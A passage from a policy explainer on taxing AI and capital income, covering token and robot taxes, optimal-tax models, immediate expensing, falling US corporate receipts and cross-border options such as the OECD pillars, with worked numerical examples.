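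That would fix the location problem, but tokens are an unreliable unit of measurement. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks, "How do you actually identify one token in a digital world?" AI companies split text into tokens in different ways, so the same claims form can be 900 tokens for one model and 1,200 for another. A flat charge would also raise the price of cheap models most in percentage terms. At $1 per million tokens, it would triple the price of a model that costs 50 cents per million and add 4 percent to the price of one that costs $25. A broker that runs a free model on its own computers would generate no invoice to tax.

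Taxing a percentage of the bill solves the counting problem but not the problem of the missing invoice. It also makes the token tax very similar to a value-added tax on one kind of service. The one important difference is that the broker can claim back the value-added tax it pays on its supplies, so only the final customer is taxed, but it cannot claim back a typical token tax, which becomes part of its costs.

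### The argument against taxing inputs

Economists' objection to taxes on robots, chips and the business use of AI goes back to a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Production is efficient when moving workers, machines and materials among companies could not increase the output of one product without reducing the output of another. According to the theorem, a government that can tax people's incomes and spending well enough should leave production efficient, even if it needs a lot of revenue and wants to redistribute much of it. It should therefore not tax what companies buy from one another.

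In the broker's case, the AI service uses up $150,000 of resources a year. If the ten clerks can do other work worth more than that, switching to the service raises total output, and a tax that prevents the switch also prevents that gain. If the switch goes ahead, the government can tax part of the gain and compensate the clerks if their new jobs pay less.

The conclusion depends on several premises, and none of them holds completely.

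The case for production efficiency assumes that the government can tax every product and every kind of work at its own rate. Rebelo and colleagues point out that this means taxing clerks and engineers differently even when they earn the same amount, whereas real income taxes apply one schedule to everybody. Using a single schedule does not by itself justify a robot tax. If engineers were just faster clerks, a robot tax could not change the ratio between their hourly wages, and production efficiency would still be the best policy. It stops being the best policy when tax authorities cannot distinguish occupations and machines also widen the pay gap between them.

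Companies must also earn no untaxed economic rent, which is profit above the normal return. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) rules out such rent by assuming that companies compete and that doubling all inputs doubles output. Large AI suppliers may earn far more than the normal return. A tax on their services might indirectly capture some of the excess if they absorbed the tax instead of raising their prices.

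Prices must reflect costs to society, and they don't when a data center drains a town's water supply without paying for the shortage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) also lists creative displacement and systemic risks from rapid AI development among the costs that others bear. A tax on the harm itself, such as water use or emissions, targets these costs more accurately than a tax on AI. Unemployment is harder to handle. If the clerks find no other work, the broker saves $350,000 by dismissing them, but society gives up $500,000 worth of their time and gets little in return beyond their leisure.

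The government must also be able to collect the taxes it chooses. Where most people work informally and shops deal in cash, a tax on what a few large companies buy may be the best it can manage.

### Models in which a small robot tax makes sense

Rebelo and colleagues built a model with a single income tax schedule. Workers choose a routine or non-routine occupation when young and cannot change it later. Automation gets cheaper every decade and widens the pay gap between the two groups.

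The government would like to treat routine workers more generously, but it sees only what people earn. If benefits for clerks are too generous, a highly paid engineer could cut her hours until she earned a clerk's income and collect the same benefits. A robot tax makes routine workers more valuable to employers and narrows the pay gap, so the engineer gains less by cutting her hours and the government can be more generous to clerks. The tax also reduces economic efficiency somewhat.

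In a model calibrated to the US economy, the best robot tax is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the second decade, 0.6 percent in the third, and zero after that. By that point, the workers who chose routine jobs before automation took off have retired, and younger people have chosen their occupations knowing that automation was coming. A permanent tax would weaken younger people's incentive to learn non-routine skills. Rebelo and colleagues concede that a government would find it hard to keep to this schedule, because in each later decade it would be tempted to extend the tax to help the routine workers of that time.

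In the model, automation raises both output and total tax revenue, and the robot tax exists only to help redistribute income. The model therefore doesn't support the argument that robots must be taxed to replace lost payroll tax revenue.

Costinot and Werning reach a similar result with fewer assumptions about how robots and people work together. They show that the best tax rate on robots depends mainly on how much an extra robot changes relative wages across the pay scale, which economists can estimate. If robots lowered all wages by the same percentage, the rate would be zero. Using estimates of industrial robots' effect on American wages between 1990 and 2007, they calculated a rate of 4.28 percent in their April 2022 draft, with alternatives from 3.78 to 6.42 percent. Dizikes reports a range of 1 to 3.7 percent for the published version. Werning said advocates of a steep tax are "qualitatively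 right, but quantitatively off".

The best rate may also fall as automation spreads, even if inequality keeps rising, because each additional robot then does less to relative wages.

A tax of this size would replace almost none of the lost revenue. At 4.28 percent, the broker would pay $6,420 a year on its $150,000 service. If taxes and contributions made up 40 percent of the clerks' cost, as in the earlier translation company example, the government would lose $200,000 a year while the clerks were out of work. Taxing the broker's $350,000 of extra profit at the same combined 40 percent, once the broker had paid it out to its owners, would raise $140,000.

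Both studies are about machines that replace routine workers, but AI increasingly does the work of analysts and programmers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) studies this newer situation and finds that taxing AI becomes the best policy once cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. Its authors think rapid progress in AI could soon bring that about. If they are right, the case for taxing AI software could get stronger during the same years in which Rebelo and colleagues would phase out the robot tax.

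The effect on inequality also depends on how the government uses the revenue. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), if the government pays out the revenue equally to everyone, a tax on AI software can reduce short-run inequality even more than a general tax on capital, because fewer people own AI than own other assets. In the same model, the general capital tax reduces inequality less if the revenue subsidizes wages, and increases inequality if it subsidizes AI.

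### Taxing AI to save jobs

Some advocates of taxing AI care more about employment than revenue. Raghuram Rajan, a former chief economist of the IMF, wrote the essay *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026). Its data are on AI use by companies. In a US Census Bureau survey, 20 percent of firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI in May 2026, compared with 37 percent of firms with at least 250. The essay does not estimate how many jobs a tax would save.

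Rajan argues that an American company makes social security contributions for each worker but not for AI. He would offset this with a tax on AI tokens that starts low and rises with experience, and he would extend it to foreign suppliers, whose sales are harder to track. He also suggests a tax credit for training workers. Companies could use a third of the credit for each year the worker stays employed, at that firm or another, and the government could limit the credit to offsetting the token tax.

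Suppose the broker's AI service cost $480,000 instead of $150,000. The clerks cost $500,000, of which about $465,000 is wages and about $35,000 is the employer's share of US payroll taxes. Automating would save the broker $20,000, but only because of the payroll tax. That looks like the bias Rajan describes.

Under the Diamond–Mirrlees premises, however, there is nothing to correct. Other employers pay the same payroll tax, so any company that hires the clerks must expect them to produce at least $500,000 of value. The economy therefore gains when a machine takes over their old job for $480,000. Rajan's remedy makes more sense if the clerks stay unemployed, so a ministry's view of it should depend on how quickly displaced workers in its country find jobs.

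Gordon and Patel object to AI taxes mainly because slowing automation conflicts with raising money. A tax heavy enough to stop companies from using AI destroys its own base, so a tax can raise serious money only if it leaves most AI use in place. Of the taxes they compare, a tax on computing and a token tax would spread their cost through the economy wherever AI is an input. Only a tax on windfall profits would avoid discouraging AI, but such profits are hard to capture and the revenue might be years away. They prefer to tax capital income more effectively in general, through options including higher rates on company profits and capital gains. They warn that a narrow AI tax could create a "fiscal illusion" that the budget problem is solved. Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur examined the proposals again in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026).

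Hebous and Klemm, economists at the IMF, reach a similar conclusion by asking who bears the burden of a tax. AI has no income of its own to give up. If the broker has to pay a token tax, its owners earn less, its customers pay more, or the AI company cuts its price and its shareholders earn less. Lawmakers cannot choose among these outcomes, which depend on how much competition each company faces. The effect of a tax on the AI company's rent is more predictable, because a company that already charges the most profitable price has no reason to change it. Hebous and Klemm want tax policy to capture such rents, address the problems of taxing across borders, and protect equity without stifling innovation. This is harder than imposing a token tax, because the company's accounts do not separate rent from the reward for risky research, and it may book its profits in another country.

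### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

The most developed alternative to the IMF's advice is a tax on consumption. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood ask how the best mix of taxes changes if machines become able to do nearly all economically valuable work. (*Future tax policy* (Korinek, 2026) states that Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council of Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.) They consider two stages. In the first, human labor loses its importance but people are still the consumers. In the second, autonomous AI systems also use much of what the economy produces.

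They begin with a limit on labor taxes. Let α be capital's share of output, so that labor's share is 1 − α, and let ε be the percentage by which people work more when their after-tax pay rises by 1 percent. The most that any labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

The table uses an ε of 0.5.

| Capital's share of output | Labor tax rate that raises the most | Most it can raise, as a share of output |
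|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 77 percent | 46 percent |
| 60 percent | 83 percent | 33 percent |
| 80 percent | 91 percent | 18 percent |
| 95 percent | 98 percent | 5 percent |

Even if a 100 percent tax on labor didn't lead anyone to work less, it could raise no more than labor's share of output, which goes to zero as capital's share approaches one. The revenue-maximizing rate rises as capital's share grows, because when people respond to a higher tax by working less, scarcer labor raises hourly pay, and this partial offset is stronger when capital's share is large. But even a rate near 100 percent would raise little relative to output once labor's share is close to zero. Labor tax revenue in dollars could still rise if output grew fast enough.

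Consumption comes next because a tax on it reaches owners as well as workers and does not penalize saving. A constant 25 percent tax on spending takes $20 out of every $100 that people use to buy things, whether the money came from wages or savings. In the model, this has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent levy on existing wealth.

Under a consumption tax that takes 20 percent of spending, a saver with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today. If she waits a year and earns 5 percent, she can buy $84 worth, which is 5 percent more. A 20 percent tax on her interest would instead cut the reward for waiting to 4 percent. The difference is about 1 percent of her money after one year, but it compounds to 25 percent after 30 years. Taxing the normal return is therefore like charging a sales tax that rises the longer she waits to buy. Korinek and Lockwood prove that,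 in their model, any government that taxes the normal return can make some people better off and no one worse off by replacing that tax with a higher consumption tax and adjusting the labor tax to keep the reward for working unchanged.

Taken literally, the model supports unrealistically high consumption tax rates. When no one earns wages and people differ only in inherited wealth, an ever-rising consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, brings society close to complete equality without discouraging saving. The authors don't expect any government to try this, because consumption taxes in practice lead to evasion, administrative costs and people doing things for themselves to avoid paying. They calculate that raising all US tax revenue from consumption would require a rate of about 37.5 percent, compared with 31 percent if it all came from personal income.

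They apply the same reasoning to AI taxes. They accept a token tax in the first stage if it applies only to households, because then it is a consumption tax. A robot or computing tax is a tax on capital, so they treat it only as a fallback. Under these rules, a family would pay the token tax on its AI tutor, but an insurance broker would pay nothing on the AI service that replaced ten clerks. Rajan's token tax would instead charge the broker and exempt the family.

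Korinek and Lockwood do allow for a different use of robot taxes while labor still matters. The taxes could steer inventors toward technology that makes workers more productive, but this stops working once labor has lost most of its value.

In the second stage, consumption taxes stop working too. Suppose AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, control nearly all capital and reinvest the proceeds in data centers and AI. Little of the money then goes to taxable goods. To give people a share, the government has to tax capital directly, including the normal return, which it was supposed to leave untaxed before.

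The authors compare this to harvesting from a growing tree. Taking too much leaves little to grow, while taking too little makes people wait for benefits they could have had earlier. In the simplest version, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent. Because the tax falls on the whole stock of capital, a 4 percent rate takes almost a quarter of the growth if the stock grows by 20 percent a year before tax. With a more realistic assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption, the best rate rises to about 11 percent, which takes more than 60 percent of that growth.

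### Where this conflicts with the IMF

Korinek and Lockwood and the IMF staff agree that governments should not tax robots today, but they disagree about what to tax first as wages shrink. The IMF emphasizes personal capital income, while Korinek and Lockwood would tax the normal return on capital only as a supplement to other taxes until the second stage. An ordinary tax on dividends and interest falls on that return and, by their analysis, discourages some of the investment that would make AI useful.

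Korinek and Lockwood allow exceptions that bring them closer to the IMF than their main conclusion suggests. If a government cannot raise its consumption tax any further, some tax on capital income becomes desirable, because a small one reduces inequality and does very little harm to saving. The best rate is higher still if capital income includes rents that the government cannot separate out. A European country with a standard value-added tax above 20 percent and AI profits concentrated in a few companies fits both conditions fairly well. The United States has no national value-added tax, so it has much more room to tax consumption, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend.

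Consumption taxes also reach owners slowly. A shareholder who reinvests all her AI profits pays no consumption tax on them until she or her heirs spend the money. In the model, this delay does no harm because the untaxed money earns the market return and the government can borrow or save in the meantime. But a heavily indebted government that has to support unemployed workers now may find the delay harmful. Those workers also pay the tax when they buy groceries. The model gives everyone an equal cash payment that more than offsets this for the poorest, but a government that adopted the tax without the payment would hurt the people it meant to help. The model also ignores the influence that great wealth brings before it is spent, which is one of Ramzanali's reasons for taxing AI.

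The harm from taxing capital depends on whether workers still need capital. The usual argument is that machines make workers more productive, so a tax on machines eventually lowers wages. According to TaxProf Blog, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced robotics and AI undermine this reasoning, while the economist Brian Albrecht replies that it remains correct as long as robots haven't completely replaced workers. Most adults still work, so Albrecht's condition holds, and a ministry should expect that a heavy tax on the normal return would lower wages to some extent.

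Adrian Brown of the Windfall Trust told the IMF's Bangkok session that taxes on capital provide only about 15 percent of government revenue on average in OECD countries, Bangkokbiznews reported. In his organization's model, revenue falls by 3 to 4 percent if AI displaces 30 percent of workers within ten years, and by about 8 percent if profits also move abroad. To make up the larger loss from capital alone, governments would have to collect about 50 percent more from it than they do now. Few could do that by raising the rate on dividends, so most would need consumption taxes as well, even if they preferred to raise capital taxes first.

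## Deciding whether to tax companies or their owners

A government that wants more revenue from capital can tax companies when they earn a profit, or tax shareholders when the profit reaches them. The IMF reportedly advises taxing shareholders more heavily. The choice makes little difference for a company that earns all its money at home, belongs entirely to residents and pays out its whole profit. If the profit is $100, either a 25 percent company tax or a 25 percent dividend tax leaves the owners with $75.

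The results differ once companies and their owners are in different countries.

| Who owns the company and where it reports its profit | Does the home company tax apply? | Does the home personal tax apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Residents own it, profit at home | Yes | Yes |
| Foreigners own it, profit at home | Yes | No, except for any withholding on dividends |
| Residents own it, profit abroad | No | Yes |
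| Foreigners own it, profit abroad, customers at home | No | No |

For most countries, a large AI supplier belongs in the bottom row.

Governments also collect company tax sooner, because they don't have to wait for a dividend or a sale of shares. The tax applies even to profits that belong to pension funds, which many countries exempt from tax on their investments.

### A small country where investors want 5 percent

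Suppose investors can earn 5 percent a year abroad, after any tax they owe there. In a small country, someone is thinking of building a $1 million warehouse that would earn 6 percent, or $60,000 a year.

If the country has a 25 percent source-based tax on that return, the warehouse company pays $15,000 and has $45,000 left. Investors could get $50,000 abroad, so nobody builds the warehouse. To compete, a project has to earn 5 ÷ 0.75, or 6.67 percent before tax, so projects that would earn between 5 and 6.67 percent don't get built. With fewer buildings and machines, workers produce less, so employers pay them less. In the strict version of the model, workers and landowners bear the whole burden, because capital can move abroad and they can't. This is a serious drawback for a tax meant to make up for shrinking wages.

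Under a 25 percent residence-based tax, a resident who builds the warehouse keeps $45,000 of the $60,000. If she invests abroad instead, she earns $50,000 and keeps $37,500 after the same tax, so she builds at home. Her return on an ordinary investment falls from 5 percent to 3.75 percent, so she may save less. But foreigners don't owe this tax, so they will fund any local project that earns more than 5 percent.

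| | What a project must earn before tax | What residents keep on an ordinary investment |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 25 percent source-based tax | 6.67 percent | 5 percent |
| 25 percent residence-based tax | 5 percent | 3.75 percent |

This is the best economic argument for the IMF's preference for personal taxes, but it holds only under several assumptions. Capital must move freely, and the country must be too small to affect returns elsewhere. Investors must see home and foreign projects of equal risk as interchangeable. The source-based tax must fall on the normal return, with no generous write-offs. Residents must report what they earn abroad and not emigrate to avoid the personal tax.

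The second assumption does not hold for large economies. If enough capital left the United States to push returns elsewhere down to 4.5 percent, American projects would need to earn only 6 percent before tax instead of 6.67 percent. A residence-based tax would also do more harm in the United States than in a small country, because a fall in American saving would leave less money to invest worldwide.

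Company taxes still affect investment in a large economy. *Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studies the 2017 US tax act, which cut the federal company tax rate from 35 to 21 percent. Companies with larger tax cuts increased their investment more. Using a model fitted to those responses, the economists estimate that the act raised domestic company investment by 10 percent in the short run and the capital stock by 6 percent in the long run. They also found that American multinationals with new tax incentives to invest abroad invested more at home as well, whereas in the simple model each dollar invested abroad means a dollar less at home.

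The result also weakens for companies that depend on local owners. A bakery cannot easily raise money from foreign investors. Suppose its owner has $50,000 that she could use to buy a new oven or to pay off a 5 percent mortgage. Paying off the mortgage saves her 5 percent tax-free, so with a 25 percent personal tax on business profit, the oven has to earn 6.67 percent before tax to be worth buying. For her, the personal tax works just like the company tax in the warehouse example. A ministry should therefore expect a tax on owners to discourage small and young companies more than listed companies.

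### How immediate expensing spares the normal return

A government can redesign its company tax so that it no longer discourages investment in the warehouse. The simplest way is immediate expensing, which lets the company deduct the full cost in the first year.

Suppose a company that pays 25 percent tax buys a $100 machine. One year later, the machine brings in $105 and is then worthless, so it earns the normal return of 5 percent.

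1. The company deducts $100 from this year's profit and saves $25 in tax, so the machine costs its owners only $75.
2. A year later, the company pays 25 percent of the whole $105, or $26.25, because it has no deductions left.
3. The owners keep $78.75, which is 5 percent more than the $75 they put in.

The government in effect puts up a quarter of the money and takes a quarter of the proceeds. On a $100 machine that earns only the normal return of 5 percent, it gives up $25 and gets back $26.25 a year later. If it borrows at 5 percent, the extra $1.25 only covers its interest, so the tax raises nothing.

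If the machine instead brings in $125, of which $20 is economic rent, the company pays $31.25. That is $5 more than before, and the extra $5 is 25 percent of the rent. The table compares this with an ordinary company tax, which lets the company deduct the $100 only when the machine wears out.

| Machine brings in | When the company deducts the cost | Owners' money | Tax a year later | Owners keep | Owners' return |
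|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $105 | When it wears out | $100 | $1.25 | $103.75 | 3.75 percent |
| $105 | Immediately | $75 | $26.25 | $78.75 | 5 percent |
| $125 | When it wears out | $100 | $6.25 | $118.75 | 18.75 percent |
| $125 | Immediately | $75 | $31.25 | $93.75 | 25 percent |

The owners of the better machine earn 25 percent, as they would with no tax, but on $75 instead of $100. The government takes a quarter of their profit without making the investment less attractive.

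The company needs enough other profit to use the $100 deduction right away. A start-up with no other profit has to wait, and it loses part of the benefit unless the government pays a refund or adds interest to the unused deduction.

Interest deductions cause the opposite problem. If the company borrows the $75 at 5 percent and also deducts the $3.75 of interest, it saves another $0.94 in tax, so a machine that earns only 3.75 percent breaks even. The government would be subsidizing machines that aren't worth buying, which is the bias toward automation that the IMF wants to avoid. A ministry that introduces expensing should limit the interest deduction at the same time.

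The tax rate also has to stay the same. If the government raised it to 35 percent after the company bought the machine, the owners would keep $68.25 of the $105 and lose money on a sound investment. If a ministry plans to raise company tax once AI profits appear, investors will anticipate the increase.

### What the Fiscal Monitor estimated

The October 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* recommends a company tax of this kind. According to Lawder, the report estimates that typical company taxes raise the cost of capital by 15 to 20 percent on average, partly because companies can't deduct the full value of their investment costs. The increase is a percentage of the return investors require, so where they want 5 percent, a project has to earn 5.75 to 6 percent. The typical tax is therefore less damaging than the one in the warehouse example.

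IMF staff estimate that switching to immediate deductions for investment while still taxing rents could raise the long-run capital stock by 6.4 percent in advanced economies and 8.2 percent in low-income ones. Output would be 2.1 to 2.7 percent higher. The output gains are about a third of the increases in capital, as in a standard growth model where capital receives about a third of income. If AI raised capital's share, the same increase in capital would add more to output, and the case for sparing investment from tax would be stronger.

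The estimate for advanced economies is close to the 6 percent that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues calculated for the 2017 US act. The reforms differed, since the US act relied heavily on a lower rate, but the similar results make the IMF's figure more believable.

Rodrigo Valdés, the head of the IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department, said in the news release *Fiscal Monitor Report Annual Meetings, 2026* (2026) that the analysis was about supporting growth "without sacrificing revenues". Immediate expensing makes that hard at first. The government gives up tax on the normal return and loses revenue to larger deductions years before any extra growth arrives, so it needs other revenue in the meantime.

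A tax on personal capital income could provide some of it. The company tax would then take a share of the rent that companies earn in the country, including rent that belongs to foreigners, while the personal tax would cover residents' capital income from anywhere in the world. In a small country, neither tax would much discourage local investment by companies that can raise money abroad. The IMF's two messages of autumn 2026 therefore complement each other, although nobody at the IMF appears to have publicly presented them as a single plan.

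Many governments are already moving in roughly this direction. The OECD (2026) reported in September that recent personal income tax reforms generally aim to make the tax more progressive, partly by changing how capital income is taxed, while company tax reforms still focus on investment and competitiveness.

### Why US company tax fell during the AI boom

In the United States, pre-tax company earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026). Company tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24 percent, over roughly the same period (the first nine months of the fiscal year that began in October 2025), according to Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates reported in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Total federal receipts rose by $142 billion.

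Deductions for new equipment can produce this result. A hypothetical data center company pays 25 percent tax. It normally has income of $100 million a year before equipment costs and spends $40 million a year on equipment that lasts five years. During an AI boom, it more than doubles that spending for a year.

| $ million | Normal year | Boom year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before equipment costs | 100 | 120 | 130 |
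| Equipment bought | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| Profit with equipment costs spread over five years | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Tax if it spreads the deductions | 15 | 17.5 | 20 |
| Tax with immediate expensing | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |

The profit reported to shareholders, which spreads investment costs over time, rises from $60 million to $70 million in the boom year. With immediate expensing, the company's tax bill halves that same year.

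The 2025 tax act let companies deduct the full cost of machinery and research immediately, which is known as expensing. The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group that supports expensing, expected company tax payments to be low for the next few years as a result. It argues that this will reflect a change in the timing of deductions, "not a collapse of the corporate tax base". That is correct for any one machine, since the company can deduct its cost only once. But if companies buy more equipment every year, they will keep claiming new deductions before the old ones run out, and the government may wait a long time for the delayed tax. If much of the equipment earns only the normal return, that tax will only repay the government's interest.

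The drop began early in the fiscal year, with company tax falling to $81 billion from October to December, from $109 billion a year earlier, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for December 2025* (2026). The new law probably explains most of it. However, CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026) reported that collections by mid-May were also somewhat lower than CBO had projected in February, after the law was enacted. An unexpectedly large investment boom might account for the rest, but CBO said the reasons would become clearer only with more data.

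Taxes on people held up much better than taxes on companies. From October to April, the taxes that employers and other payers withheld rose by 3 percent, from $2,154 billion to $2,228 billion, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Other individual income and payroll taxes, which include much of what people pay on investment gains and business profits, rose by 11 percent after refunds. So far, the AI boom has coincided with a fall in American company tax but not in taxes on pay, almost the reverse of the problem the IMF describes.

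Taxes on personal capital income can't replace all the revenue lost from taxes on labor, because a company that spends its cash on data centers has less to pay out as dividends.

### Countries that use AI but own little of it

However high its rate, a personal tax on a country's residents cannot reach profits that belong to foreign shareholders. Suppose a foreign AI supplier earns a profit of $40 billion on worldwide sales of $100 billion. It sells $2 billion of AI services in a country whose residents own 0.1 percent of its shares. Even if it paid out its whole profit, those residents would receive only $40 million, and a 25 percent dividend tax would raise $10 million. The country accounts for 2 percent of the supplier's sales, and 2 percent of its profit is $800 million. If the government could tax that amount at 25 percent, it would collect $200 million.

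Ordinary company tax doesn't help much, because the supplier has little taxable profit in the country. Its local office may handle only marketing, while the profit goes to whichever subsidiary owns the software. According to the Windfall Trust, Google pays over 80 percent of its company tax in the United States, where it earns less than half of its revenue.

Part of the problem is that countries lack the legal right to tax certain income from highly digital businesses, as Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) point out in the IMF working paper *Taxing Cross-Border Services*. They also describe how companies still shift profits through the prices they charge for cross-border services. A local subsidiary might pay its foreign parent $90 million for AI services that cost far less to provide, deduct the full amount, and leave the profit in a low-tax country.

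Countries that do host the profits risk relying on tax revenue they could lose. Ireland gets much of its company tax from a small number of multinationals, and *Options for Strengthening Ireland's Fiscal Framework* (Rozenov, Lam and colleagues, 2025) calls this dependence a significant risk to the country's budget. The paper proposes a debt limit and a spending rule to keep Ireland from relying on that revenue. A country that attracted a few AI companies with low taxes would face the same risk.

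### What happens when one country raises its company tax

A government that dislikes this outcome can try raising its own company tax rate. A study of company tax returns in 16 countries estimated that small increases would raise revenue in all of them, even after companies adjusted the income they report, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Tax Study Finds Small Rate Hikes Raise Revenue in 16 Countries*. However, *The Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income Across Countries* (Agostini, Asatryan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that identical reforms can have sharply different effects on revenue in different countries.

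For example, a country with $100 billion of taxable profit collects $25 billion at a rate of 25 percent. If it raises the rate to 26 percent, it gains $0.74 billion if taxable profit shrinks by 1 percent, but only $0.22 billion if it shrinks by 3 percent. As Brookings explains, the estimates don't show whether companies moved real activity or just changed their reporting. A ministry needs to know which, because better enforcement can recover profit that companies only report abroad but can't bring back a closed factory.

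The chapter "Intangible Yet Real" in the IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* covers these cross-border effects. Its main estimate concerns foreign direct investment, the money companies spend on buying or building businesses abroad. When a country raises its company tax rate by one percentage point relative to other countries' rates, inflows of this investment fall by a total of about 0.5 percent of GDP over three years, according to Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*.

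In a country with a GDP of $500 billion, that would be $2.5 billion less foreign investment. If taxable company profits were a tenth of GDP, the extra percentage point would raise up to $1.5 billion over the same three years. Comparing these amounts overstates the country's loss, which is only the wages, profits and taxes that the investment would have generated, not the full $2.5 billion.

Foreign direct investment figures are also an imperfect measure of investment in factories and equipment. In *International Tax Spillovers and Tangible Investment*, Keen, Liu and Pallan used new data on physical investment and found that foreign tax rates had larger effects than the earlier consensus. They think the earlier estimates were too low because the direct investment data are biased. Foreign tax rates appear to matter about as much as the host country's own. A country could therefore lose investment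 when its neighbors cut their rates, even if it keeps its own unchanged.

The chapter also warns that tax cuts financed by borrowing raise interest rates worldwide and crowd out investment in other countries. In the warehouse example, if a large country's borrowing raised the world return from 5 to 5.5 percent, projects in the small country would have to earn 7.33 percent before its 25 percent company tax, even though its own policies had not changed.

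One country's corporate tax cut can also benefit other countries. *Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms* (Dyrda, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the 2017 US cut led American multinationals to invest more in intangible assets such as technology, which raised output at their foreign subsidiaries. The IMF chapter lists knowledge transfers among the cross-border effects, alongside profit shifting and the relocation of investment.

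The paper's most useful finding for a ministry is that stronger rules against tax avoidance supported output while protecting revenue. A small country can tighten these rules without raising its tax rate, so they are a sensible place to start.

Large economies have more freedom to raise rates. Milin argues in *Why Doesn’t the US Tax Its Big Corporations More?*, published by the progressive Roosevelt Institute, that the United States taxes companies less than similar countries do and could raise those taxes without becoming less competitive. The American evidence suggests that higher taxes would reduce investment somewhat. But the largest AI companies report much of their profit in the United States, so it could collect a lot from a tax on rents that would raise almost nothing in a country that only buys AI.

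### Ways to tax AI profits across borders

The main alternatives to a personal tax are an excess-profit tax, a tax on foreign companies' sales, and changes to the global rules for taxing multinationals.

An excess-profit tax adds a higher rate on profit above the normal return. With AI, the translation company in the first example earned $2.8 million, of which $2 million was rent, so an extra 10 percent on the rent would raise $0.2 million without increasing the tax on the normal return. The tax is harder to apply to risky research. Suppose investors put $100 million into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail and one returns $1,050 million, which gives the investors an ordinary 5 percent return on their $1 billion. If the tax office looked only at the survivor, it would count $945 million as profit above the normal return. A 25 percent tax on that would take $236 million and turn the investors'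 gain into a 19 percent loss. The government can avoid this by refunding part of the losses on the failed companies, but most treasuries are reluctant to send money to bankrupt companies.

A more basic flaw for countries that import AI is that the tax reaches only the profit a foreign supplier reports locally. If the supplier's local office reports a profit of $20 million, even a 50 percent tax on all of it would raise only $10 million.

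A tax on sales avoids this problem because a government can see what customers pay more easily than it can work out the supplier's profit. At 3 percent, a tax on the supplier's $2 billion of local sales would raise $60 million. If the supplier keeps 40 cents of every dollar as profit, the tax takes 7.5 percent of that profit. A weaker competitor that keeps 5 cents would lose 60 percent. *Corporate Income Taxation and Investment* (Demougin, Kiss and colleagues, 2026), a review of research for the European Union, reports that business taxes on turnover distort and discourage investment more than taxes on profit. The supplier may also pass the tax on to local customers, as it might with a token tax.

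More than 140 countries had committed to a better, OECD-coordinated solution. Its first part, Pillar One, would let countries tax some of a multinational's profit according to where its customers are. The customers' countries would share the right to tax a quarter of the profit above 10 percent of revenue, in proportion to sales there. The AI supplier has $30 billion of profit above that level, so $7.5 billion would be shared. The importing country's 2 percent would be $150 million, and a 25 percent tax on it would raise $37.5 million. According to the Windfall Trust, Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections.

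Pillar Two sets a minimum tax rate of 15 percent for multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If one country taxes a company below that rate, others can collect the difference. The OECD estimated that this would raise $155 billion to $190 billion a year worldwide, but the minimum tax will now exempt American multinationals, including many of the largest AI suppliers. Apple and Google already pay about 15.6 percent worldwide, so the minimum might not have raised much more from them anyway.

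The Windfall Trust wants to turn both parts into a progressive global company tax. The largest and most profitable multinationals would pay a higher minimum rate, perhaps 25 percent, while each country would set its own rates for smaller companies. The group roughly estimates that this would raise at least $400 billion a year in extra revenue. It also suggests raising the share of profit that goes to customers' countries from 25 percent to as much as 50 percent.

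| Measure | What the importing country might collect from the supplier |
|---|---|
| 25 percent tax on residents' dividends | $10 million |
| 3 percent tax on local sales | $60 million |
| Pillar One, with a quarter of the profit above 10 percent of revenue | $37.5 million |
| Pillar One, with half of it | $75 million |
| Higher global minimum rate alone | Possibly nothing |

In the last row, a minimum rate makes the supplier pay more tax somewhere, but most of the money may go to the countries where it reports its profit. How governments divide the profit therefore matters more to an importing country than the minimum rate does.

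Basing the rate on a company's total profit has its own weakness, because a large profit isn't necessarily rent. A company with $1 trillion of capital that earns a normal return of 5 percent has a profit of $50 billion and no rent, while a small software company might earn ten times its normal return. The progressive tax would discourage investment by the first company and miss the rent earned by the second. The Windfall Trust acknowledges that large companies would also have a reason to split into smaller legal entities.

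Any version depends on the United States, which has reasons to resist. Dyrda and colleagues found that a global minimum tax reduces American GDP and tax revenue if it lets low-tax countries collect additional tax from American multinationals' subsidiaries. The Windfall Trust presents its proposal as a long-term strategy and hopes that upheaval from AI will make governments more willing to cooperate.

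It also lists public stakes in AI companies as another idea worth considering. If the importing country's government bought 2 percent of the supplier, it would be entitled to $800 million of the annual profit without a treaty. But it would have to pay the market price, which already includes the profits investors expect. At 25 times earnings, the stake would cost $20 billion, and the government would come out ahead only if AI proved more profitable than investors had expected. The stake would work as insurance, since the shares would gain most if AI companies took more of the country's income than planned for.

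## Setting rates on wages, dividends and interest

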